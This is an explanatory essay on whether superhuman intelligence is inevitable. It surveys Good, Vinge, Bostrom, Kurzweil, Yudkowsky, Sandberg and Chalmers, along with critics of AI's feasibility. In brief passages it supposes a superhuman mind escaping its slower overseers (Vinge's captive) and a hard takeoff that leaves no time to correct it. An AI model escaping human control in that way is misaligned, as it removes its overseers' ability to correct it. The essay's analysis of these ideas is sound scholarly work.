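# Is superhuman intelligence inevitable, whatever route leads to it?

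## What does it mean to call superhuman intelligence inevitable?

Superhuman intelligence is a mind or system that clearly outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1960s, a number of scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued that people will build such a mind or become one. Some of them add that its arrival does not depend on any particular invention. If artificial intelligence (AI) fails to produce it, they argue, then computer copies of brains, genetic engineering or something else will. Many call its arrival the Singularity, the turning point at which superhuman intelligence begins to drive events. All of these thinkers believe it will come, but they disagree about its cause, its speed and how much of it anyone can predict.

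### What counts as superhuman

Definitions of superhuman intelligence differ in how capable something must be and in what kinds of things count. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in the survey paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers "any intellect" that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, whether it is a machine, an altered human or a group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, considers only machines and sets a much higher standard. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, meet neither definition because each is superhuman in only one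 domain. The 2026 paper describes current general-purpose models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

The standard for superhuman intelligence matters to the argument because one of the supposed routes to it runs through organised groups of people. If the standard is the best individual, a large university arguably surpassed it long ago, and the claim of inevitability is true but uninteresting. No group of ordinary humans will ever surpass the standard if it is instead the best that any group of humans could do. Anyone who counts organisations among the routes presumably means groups that think far better than today's do, with much help from machines.

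Superhuman minds could also differ from one another in kind. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. Vinge's example is a captive in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly. The captive gets a year of thought for every half-minute of theirs, and Vinge had little doubt that the captive would find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone cannot provide. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. A strongly superhuman mind would surpass a sped-up human roughly as a human surpasses that dog.

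Five routes recur in the literature:

- AI: engineers build a machine whose general abilities grow past the human level.
- Whole brain emulation: technicians scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model of it that behaves as that brain would.
- Biological enhancement: genetic engineering or other biological means raise the intellect that people are born with or develop.
- Brain-computer interfaces: a link between a brain and a computer becomes so close that the two together amount to one superhuman thinker.
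- Networks and organisations: many people and their computers combine into a system that outthinks any human.

Enhancement, interfaces and networks are usually called intelligence amplification, because they raise the abilities of humans, singly or in groups, instead of building a separate mind. The different routes may also lead to different kinds of superhuman intelligence. An emulated brain on a fast computer would be weakly superhuman almost by definition, while a machine of new design might be unlike a human mind from the start.

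### Where the claim comes from

The argument that later writers built on included only one route to superhuman intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

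In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that nobody needed a machine with the intelligence of a man, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

Good was more confident that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion than that anyone would soon build one, a difference that quotations of the passage tend to blur. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed, but he considered it only "more probable than not" that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, and it wasn't. He also didn't propose a second route. He expected people and computers in close partnership to perform the best intellectual feats for a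 while, but he treated the partnership as a stopgap until the machine arrived and as a way of attracting grants for it.

Good had derived an outcome from a mechanism, but Vinge predicted the outcome without specifying a mechanism. In January 1983 the magazine *Omni* published a short opinion piece that Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", a line quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify the piece as the first published statement that the Singularity is inevitable. They also point out that Vinge was surer of the event than of the process that would bring it about, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important".

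Even in the 1983 piece, Vinge implied that a large enough catastrophe would at least postpone the Singularity. He complained that the Singularity made it impossible to write realistic stories about the far future, so an author who wanted to set one more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, in the 1993 essay, Vinge named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote in a parenthesis that having several possible means was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". The idea that superhuman intelligence will come whatever happens to any one line of research began with this remark,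 which Vinge did little to defend. He added that the first three means depend on better computer hardware, so the four may provide closer to two separate reasons for confidence. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he based that forecast on the hardware trend, not on the number of routes.

Bostrom (2014) later put the idea more plainly in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that several paths "should get there eventually" but nobody knows which will get there first. All five ways end in superhuman machines. Three are approaches to AI research: borrowing principles from the brain, working from mathematics, and relying on brute computing power. Another is whole brain emulation, and the last is enhancing human biology and institutions, which Bostrom recommends chiefly because cleverer people would better manage the arrival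 of superhuman machines.

### The argument in steps

Neither essay sets out the argument premise by premise, and the overview *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the assumptions behind talk of superintelligence and the Singularity have received little detailed study. The argument below is reconstructed from what Vinge and Bostrom do write.

1. Superhuman intelligence is possible.
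2. Several routes lead to it.
3. If something blocks one route, the others stay open.
4. People will keep trying.
5. There is enough time.
6. So superhuman intelligence will arrive.

In premise 1, "possible" has to mean that humans, starting from where they are, could bring about superhuman intelligence, not just that the laws of physics allow it. The human brain shows that nature can produce human-level intelligence, but not that anything higher is achievable. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, since a digital mind can run faster on better hardware, copy itself exactly and share what it learns. Vinge was less certain of this than his reputation suggests. Participants in a 1992 workshop he reported on generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe.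 If the minority was right, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity".

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. The number of routes depends partly on how finely one divides them. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superhuman AI: more computing power, new kinds of AI design, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. All four are open to a laboratory that already has the machines and the electricity, but a halt in the production of advanced chips would obstruct all of them. Premise 3 makes the argument independent of routes, and however many routes premise 2 lists, premise 3 fails if several of them have a shared condition, meaning something they all need.

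Premise 4 concerns what people want and what others allow them to do. Vinge supports it by arguing that competition would defeat any attempt at a ban. Premise 5 includes no date, and Bostrom says he has no strong opinion about how long superhuman intelligence will take to arrive.

There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Even if the goal is possible, some route is always open, and people keep trying for a very long time, they might still fail, because people can fail forever at something within their power. If "enough time" means enough to guarantee success, premise 5 already contains the conclusion. If it only means a great deal of time, the argument needs a further premise, that persistent effort towards a possible goal eventually succeeds or at least becomes ever more likely to have succeeded. Much of the dispute over "eventually" is about that unstated premise.

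### Four readings of "inevitable"

People who call superhuman intelligence inevitable may mean any of four things by it.

The boldest version of the claim is that superhuman intelligence will arrive whatever happens. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close to this when he calls the Singularity our "destiny", a word that Fisher and Severini highlight. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar view of history in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

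A more careful writer may hold that superhuman intelligence is certain unless civilisation ends. This is the natural reading of Bostrom's 2014 article, which gives only two reasons why machines might never have it. Some other dangerous technology might destroy us first, or we might fall victim to a different existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects. But *5 Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen*, the version of the article in Live Science, says in the same passage that the outcome is "of course not certain to occur", and it presents catastrophe as something that could happen rather than as the only possible obstacle.

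That wording is closer to a claim that superhuman intelligence will very probably arrive, and that if it does not, the reason may be one nobody has listed. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom held this view in 2009. He named two conditions for a posthuman future, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence proves feasible, and he thought each was likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini use the label "strong" for those who think technology will inevitably transform society and "weak" for those who think it probably will.

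The remaining reading is that nobody can prevent superhuman intelligence. This claim is about the power of governments, companies and citizens, and it differs from the other readings more than it seems to.

Vinge's 1993 essay shows how the claim that nobody can prevent superhuman intelligence can be mistaken for the claim that it will happen. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, arguing that even governments in deadly fear of it would fail to stop it, because whoever gave up an advance in automation would hand the advantage to someone else. If he was right, this answers people who hope for a ban, but not those who doubt that machines can think or that computers will ever match the brain. Just before this passage, he had taken both doubts seriously enough to write that "maybe it won't happen at all". Nobody can prevent a thunderstorm over Paris tomorrow, but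 there may not be one. Yet a few paragraphs later Vinge calls the Singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, and a hurried reader will think he has answered the doubts as well.

The opposite confusion is also possible. If every government able to stop AI is sure to prefer having it, AI could be almost certain to arrive even though those governments could prevent it. Showing that nobody will stop AI takes different evidence from showing that nobody can, and premise 4 requires only the weaker claim, that nobody will.

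At least once, Vinge claimed less than any of the four readings. A profile by Elon University records him telling an interviewer in the mid-1990s that his vision was "very narrow": if we ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will follow soon. This is Good's conditional again, and it leaves open whether we will succeed.

The numbered argument cannot show that superhuman intelligence is unconditionally certain, because premises 4 and 5 both fail if civilisation ends. If all its premises were certain, and the gap before the conclusion were closed, it would establish that superhuman intelligence arrives unless civilisation ends. If the premises are only likely, the argument yields a probability, perhaps not a very high one. Five independent premises, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, would have a 59 per cent chance of all being true. Superhuman intelligence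 might still arrive if one of the premises were false, but the argument would no longer give a reason to expect it.

### Necessity as insensitivity

Philosophers of history can state more exactly what "whatever route leads to it" adds. In *Historical contingency* (1997), Yemina Ben-Menahem proposed measuring an outcome's necessity by its sensitivity to initial conditions. The more easily small changes in earlier events would have altered an outcome, the more contingent and the less necessary it is.

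Necessity in this sense is a matter of degree, and it is separate from determinism, the doctrine that each state of the world permits only one later state. Jeroen Bouterse (2016) explains in *Nature and history* that a slight difference at the start may still lead to a very different end in a deterministic world, while histories may part and then rejoin in a world with real chance. We were bound to end up where we are if all or most of the possible paths lead here. Bouterse's example is the First World War, which was inevitable in this sense if it also breaks out in the nearby histories where Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives the 1914 attempt on his life.

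The assassination attempt itself is an even closer match for the argument about routes. Mykola Bakaiev, in a 2019 thesis on historical counterfactuals, points out that six assassins were waiting for the archduke that day and that Gavrilo Princip killed him only after two others had failed, so the death did not depend on any one of them. Bakaiev concludes from such cases that an event with several possible causes in reserve is hard to prevent, but not necessarily inevitable.

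Route-independence is the claim that superhuman intelligence will occur whichever single route is blocked. Five routes, each either open or blocked, make 32 combinations. The claim covers the five in which exactly one route is blocked and, by implication, the one in which all are open. In the other 26, two or more routes are blocked. Those 26 may be very unlikely, but the existence of several routes does not make them so, because a single event could block more than one. All six assassins in Sarajevo, for example, needed the archduke to come to the city, so cancelling his visit would have stopped them all.

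Whether superhuman intelligence counts as inevitable also depends on which alternative histories one admits as possible. Bouterse regards this as the crucial question of meaning in disputes about inevitability, and it applies equally to the future. Ruling out a lasting worldwide ban from the start, for example, removes histories that do not lead to superhuman intelligence, and nearly all of those that remain do. Historians know how events actually turned out and can consider variations on them. With superhuman intelligence there is no actual case to vary, so a judgement that the outcome is insensitive to earlier events is itself a forecast.

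Whether an outcome counts as inevitable also depends on how it is described, a theme that Ben-Menahem takes up in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). "An American company builds a superhuman AI by 2030" depends on elections, chip factories and the health of a few dozen researchers, while "a superhuman mind of some kind exists at some time" depends on far less. Vinge's 1993 forecast included a date, so he would have had to admit surprise if 2031 began without superhuman intelligence. Someone who says only that one route or another will succeed eventually sets no deadline after which they would have to admit surprise.

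## Does leaving the route open reconcile the rival accounts of the Singularity?

A generous reader can treat Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts of the Singularity as describing different routes to the same event. On that reading, nobody has to choose between them, because the Singularity will come by whichever route turns out to be open. This works fairly well for routes such as AI and genetic enhancement, but much less well for theories about how the Singularity would unfold, which is what the three men mostly disagreed about.

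### Three schools

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky divided accounts of the Singularity into three schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim" that goes much further.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when something like AI will arrive.

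Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which hides whatever is beyond it. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and the school's core claim is that once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could predict what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did.

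The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that Good's feedback loop applies not only to machines but to any technology that raises intelligence. The strong claim is that the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all. At 1.1, it would keep growing until it hit some external limit, and Yudkowsky expected minds far above the human level to appear before physics imposed one.

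Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims of the three schools support each other, but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. He was annoyed by people who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's account is the most detailed of the three. A technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so the overall curve keeps climbing. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last.

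Kurzweil drew his main evidence from computing, plotting the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to replace them.

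This resembles the argument about routes in claiming that if one hardware technology stalls, another will take its place. Kurzweil makes this replacement part of his law, but five examples are weak evidence for it. Physics had to allow the transistor and somebody had to invent it, and the limits of the vacuum tube guaranteed neither. Other critics challenged Kurzweil's data. Theodore Modis, for example, questioned whether the historical milestones that Kurzweil used to show acceleration beyond computing were independent.

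Kurzweil expected the curve to lead to people merging with machines rather than being replaced by them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". In the 2001 essay, he wrote that even a mostly nonbiological civilisation would "remain human", since its machines would derive from biological designs.

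### Nine meanings, and one exponent

Yudkowsky's three schools leave out several meanings of "Singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine, though he agreed that accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion are the main groups. The nine also include a crisis caused by growing complexity and the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. One model he reviewed, fitted to the history of physics, puts that moment around 1925. A term that covers both a coming explosion and a slowdown that began a century ago is not very useful. AISafety.info, an introductory website about the risks of AI, reports that people who work on AI alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) no longer use the term much.

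Sandberg also reviewed the mathematics, which shows how close two of the schools are and how different their forecasts can be. In one simple model, knowledge X grows at the rate

X′ = gX^φ

where g sets the pace and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, knowledge grows exponentially for ever and never becomes infinite. If φ is even slightly above 1, it becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose that X starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent a year to begin with. With φ = 2 the model breaks down after 100 years, with φ = 1.1 after 1,000 years, and with φ = 1 it never does. All three worlds look the same at the start.

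Few people, if any, believe progress will literally become infinite. When a growth model reaches infinity at a finite date, Sandberg treats this as a sign that the model stops applying sometime before then, because growth changes character or something the model omits becomes important.

Kurzweil's law comes close to this line. In Sandberg's reconstruction, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, which produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. Sandberg could not see why those resources should grow on their own, since better knowledge would presumably help people produce more of them. With any such feedback, the curve instead reaches infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil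 tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential, largely because he found infinite information implausible.

A model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, starts when machines approach human ability and join the community of computer scientists. The larger that community, the faster computers improve, and the cheaper it becomes to add more machines. The model reaches infinity in a little under five years at his highest assumed rate of spending, and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that rate. If this is roughly right, money would affect the date much less than one might expect, but only on a route where people can buy more minds.

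The economist Robin Hanson's account of the Singularity does not require superhuman intelligence. He found that two million years of economic growth fit a short series of exponential phases, which seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first phase, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. In separate work, he concluded that machines able to substitute for human workers could cut the doubling time to months. The machines would have to be cheap and quick to manufacture, but no more intelligent than those workers.

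### The case for one event with many causes

The strongest version of the reconciliation is that the rival accounts name different causes of one event. A critic who shows that Good's machine will never exist has then ruled out only one cause, and the event could still happen through another. Vinge made the same point in a 1983 piece, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, when he wrote that whether the work is "cast in silicon or DNA" would make little difference to the ultimate results.

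Good's argument also applies to another route. In *SRG 4*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant replaced "machine" with "person" in the argument. In this version, an ultraintelligent person could improve people better than anyone else, so the next generation would be cleverer still. Another participant accepted the new version with the same caveats as the old one. LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, also includes genetically altered humans and humans with computers in their brains among the possible causes of an intelligence explosion.

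Bostrom gives the most important support in the book's second chapter, where he argues that different paths can lead to the same destination. People with enhanced brains, or better organised societies, would do science and engineering faster, which would probably hasten both whole brain emulation and AI. So a world that began with embryo selection could still end with superhuman machines. Transpolitica describes similar feedback between all of Vinge's routes, since progress on any one could produce better tools for the others.

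If Bostrom is right, Kurzweil, Vinge and Good were arguing about the order of events. But his point depends on what enhanced people would choose to do. He says enhancement might make people better at anticipating the risks of machine intelligence, and people who saw those risks might decide to wait, or not to build it. In his view, the different routes lead to similarly capable machines, but people won't necessarily use them in similar ways. How much control humans keep could well depend on the route.

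### Where the accounts conflict

The table compares the three schools with Hanson's phases of growth, the clearest case among Sandberg's models of a Singularity without superhuman minds.

| Account | Cause | Speed | Predictability | Who becomes superhuman | Superhuman intelligence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology that speeds up its own development | Smooth, over decades | Forecasts with dates, even for life afterwards | Humans merged with machines | Not at the start, but Kurzweil expects it |
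| Event horizon (Vinge) | Any mind above the human level | Anything from hours to years | Little or none afterwards | Machines, networks or enhanced humans | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that design better minds | Sudden once it begins | The direction, but not a smooth path | Machines, or possibly enhanced humans | Yes |
| Phases of growth (Hanson) | New technologies that restructure the economy | Growth becomes a hundred or more times faster | Rough timing, from earlier phases | Perhaps nobody | No |

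Kurzweil and Vinge disagree most openly about predictability. Forecasting when superhuman intelligence will arrive is compatible with an event horizon, and Vinge made such a forecast himself. The conflict arises when a forecaster extends the curve past that date. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond the first superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. Kurzweil did much the same. He expected the nonbiological intelligence of our civilisation to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of this century, and he explicitly rejected the view that nobody can see past the event horizon. He cannot know how powerful that intelligence will be if the strong form of Vinge's view is right, and he has the pace badly wrong if the strong form of the intelligence explosion view is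 right.

Their disagreement over speed is just as real. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec for the soft version. Both versions are possible, but one transition cannot be both, and the route affects which is more likely. Factories can produce machines to meet demand, whereas humans, as Sandberg notes in discussing Hanson's model, have to grow up. The ultraintelligent person of the reading group might need twenty years to raise a successor, and an explosion that slow would look much more like ordinary history to anyone living through it.

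The accounts also disagree about who becomes superhuman. Good expected machines to far surpass human intelligence, while Kurzweil expected humans to become superhuman themselves. Anyone alive at the time would surely regard these as different events, even if a historian might describe both as the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Hanson's account also shows that a Singularity and superhuman intelligence can each occur without the other. An economy of machines no cleverer than its human workers could double every few months, producing the acceleration that Kurzweil described without superhuman minds. A superhuman mind might also appear but improve only slowly, without an explosion, because each further gain was harder to find.

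These conflicts show that the reconciliation is wrong to treat each school as a route, and refuting a school as merely closing one. A route is a way of creating a superhuman mind, while a school is a theory about what drives change or what follows once such a mind exists. Evidence that each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder, for example, would weaken the case for an explosion among both machines and enhanced humans, but superhuman intelligence might still arrive by any route. Evidence for one school doesn't carry over to the others either. Sandberg warns that the long historical records people use to argue for accelerating change probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Models of how an explosion would work were scarce when he wrote.

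### What the accounts can share

The three schools can agree that superhuman intelligence will exist. This is one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the Singularity, and it makes no claim about speed or predictability. They cannot agree on when it will arrive, how fast things will then move or whose intelligence it will be. Even the claim they share need not be certain. By 2005 Vinge thought that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely non-catastrophic future.

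Definitions that include more than this tend to exclude someone's account. Transpolitica's unified definition describes an unprecedented break in history, triggered by the emergence of AIs more intelligent than humans, that lasts perhaps a decade at most and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This captures much of what Good and Vinge had in mind, but it rules out a Singularity that begins with enhanced humans, and Kurzweil would reject the claim that the outcomes are so unpredictable.

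A claim general enough for everyone to accept can be criticized for explaining very little. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about rival definitions of the Singularity, writing that a thesis needs an internal argument with premises separate from its conclusion. The claim that superhuman intelligence will exist has no such structure. It doesn't identify a mechanism, so it gives no reason to expect any particular developments before then.

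The thin claim, that superhuman intelligence will arrive by some route, is also hard to refute. Earlier forecasts were easier to test. Fisher and Severini recount that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 2005 talk, Vinge listed signs that the Singularity was failing to happen: large software projects would collapse, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. He imagined a future of legacy software "thousands of years deep". All of these would be evidence against a Singularity that depends on computers, but someone who held only the thin claim could accept them all and still expect superhuman intelligence to come from biology.

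Defenders can reply that a claim may be worth acting on even if it is too thin to explain anything. Transpolitica gives the example of a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to the decay of a radioactive atom. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everybody knows the result will be devastating, and nobody would wait for a date before trying to disarm it. Similarly, we might be sure that the arrival of superhuman minds will matter enormously even if we can't predict what they will want.

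The reply succeeds within limits, and it doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence being inevitable. A one-in-ten chance of such a bomb would be enough reason to call the disposal squad. But the squad knows what a bomb is and how to make it safe. If the strong event-horizon claim were true, we would know nothing comparable about superhuman minds, and we would have no reason to think that any given precaution would help rather than harm. Preparation requires some foresight, so anyone who recommends it must give up the strongest version of Vinge's school.

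It also requires some of the details that the reconciliation leaves out. If Good was right about the cause, the urgent problem is how to keep a machine under control. If Kurzweil was right, it may matter more who gets to merge with the machines and on what terms. Vinge wanted wide public research into intelligence amplification, partly so that people could keep up as events sped up. That makes sense for a soft takeoff, which leaves years to notice and correct mistakes. A hard takeoff of 100 hours leaves no time for that, so any precautions would have to be in place before it began.

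## How far has AI come towards superhuman intelligence, and is there a ceiling?

Superhuman intelligence can be inevitable only if people are able to create it. Chalmers gave the most careful argument that they can, at least in machines, and he numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false.

### From human-level AI to far beyond it

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

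1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will come to exist.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He also qualified every line with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, reluctance and active prevention. Most writers define superhuman intelligence as something close to AI+, so anyone who accepts the first two premises has more or less accepted the case for it, even if the third is false.

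Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain, as far as biologists can tell, is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws. If people can emulate that machine closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, the emulation will be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same, and much faster.

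A weakness of the evolutionary argument is that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about the question lives on such a planet and sees just what they would see if intelligence were common. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this objection in 2012, and Chalmers, replying to his critics, accepted that it casts doubt on the inference.

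One answer is the self-indication assumption, a rule of reasoning on which your existence favours theories with more observers. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains more intelligent beings, so the rule favours the theory that it evolves easily. Another answer is to look for evidence that we could have existed without. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would be here whether or not they had. But this shows only that evolution can easily produce octopus-level intelligence. As far as anyone knows, the further step to human-level intelligence happened only once. In the end, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the first premise mainly on emulation.

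The selection effect concerns how long a blind search for intelligence takes. This matters a great deal for breeding AIs by artificial evolution, but much less for other methods. The effect doesn't cast doubt on whether matter can be intelligent, since we are intelligent and made of matter.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the method. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents cannot produce a genius by putting in more effort. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a better emulation of a brain is only a more faithful copy of it. It might still help indirectly, if engineers ran the copies faster or experimented on them. By contrast, someone who has trained a human-level system with machine learning can improve the learning algorithm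 or train for longer, which should produce a better system.

So the two premises rest on different evidence. Emulation gives the best reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but it is among the worst ways to get past that level. Anyone who combines the two arguments has to assume that if emulation can reach human-level intelligence, some more extendible method can too. Chalmers thought this plausible, and it is more plausible in 2026, because all the leading systems come from machine learning rather than emulation.

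For the third premise, Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, even an endless chain of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose that the first generation is 10 per cent better than its makers, the next 5 per cent better than the first, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. No generation will be more than about 21 per cent better than the original designers. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

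### Arguments that it cannot be done

The journal that published Chalmers's paper also ran 26 commentaries on it. Chalmers counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and said only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Several of the best-known objections to AI do not address his argument at all.

John Searle held that a program could reproduce everything a person says and does without understanding any of it. Even if he was right, such a program would be intelligent in the sense Chalmers used, which depends only on behaviour. A machine that designed vaccines or weapons without understanding what it was doing would change the world as much as one that understood. Roger Penrose held that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But he regarded the brain as a physical mechanism, and if nature can build one that uses such processes, engineers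 may be able to as well.

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the three detailed critics, argued that a machine limited to what ordinary computers can compute could never create one that exceeds that limit. Chalmers replied that it would not need to. If brains are within the limit, then mice, apes and Einstein all are, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of the range. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. His reason is that physical processes in general seem to compute nothing more. That would include the processes in brains, which is a reason to think brains are within the limit. Both limits are real, but they apply to people as well as machines.

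More recent critics have tried to prove that one particular method, learning from examples, must fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues consider an idealised engineer who wants to learn human-like behaviour this way. The engineer can sample pairs of situations and behaviours, and must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The researchers prove by reduction that this problem is intractable, meaning that the computation needed soon becomes infeasible as the problem grows. Any method that solved it would also solve a problem already known to be intractable, which is to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts appreciably better than guessing.

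Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the flaw lies in the definition of D. Van Rooij's group introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. They have therefore shown that no learner can cope with every such distribution, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s. Human behaviour is only one of these distributions, and it is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves, which rules out nearly all the distributions that D could have been.

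Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks machines have already learned. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled images, yet machines learned to do this more than a decade ago. The proof would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Someone might still repair the proof, but they would need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which can happen to suit the task.

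In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They use an example from Ole Peters to illustrate a non-ergodic process. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.9, so over many rounds nearly every gambler loses about 5 per cent a round on average, and their wealth shrinks towards zero.

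Landgrebe and Smith argue that human minds and societies are not ergodic either, and are far less regular than the gamble. The mathematics of machine learning guarantees good performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Since people and their surroundings keep producing new situations, no training set can represent them adequately. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they say that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human mind or society.

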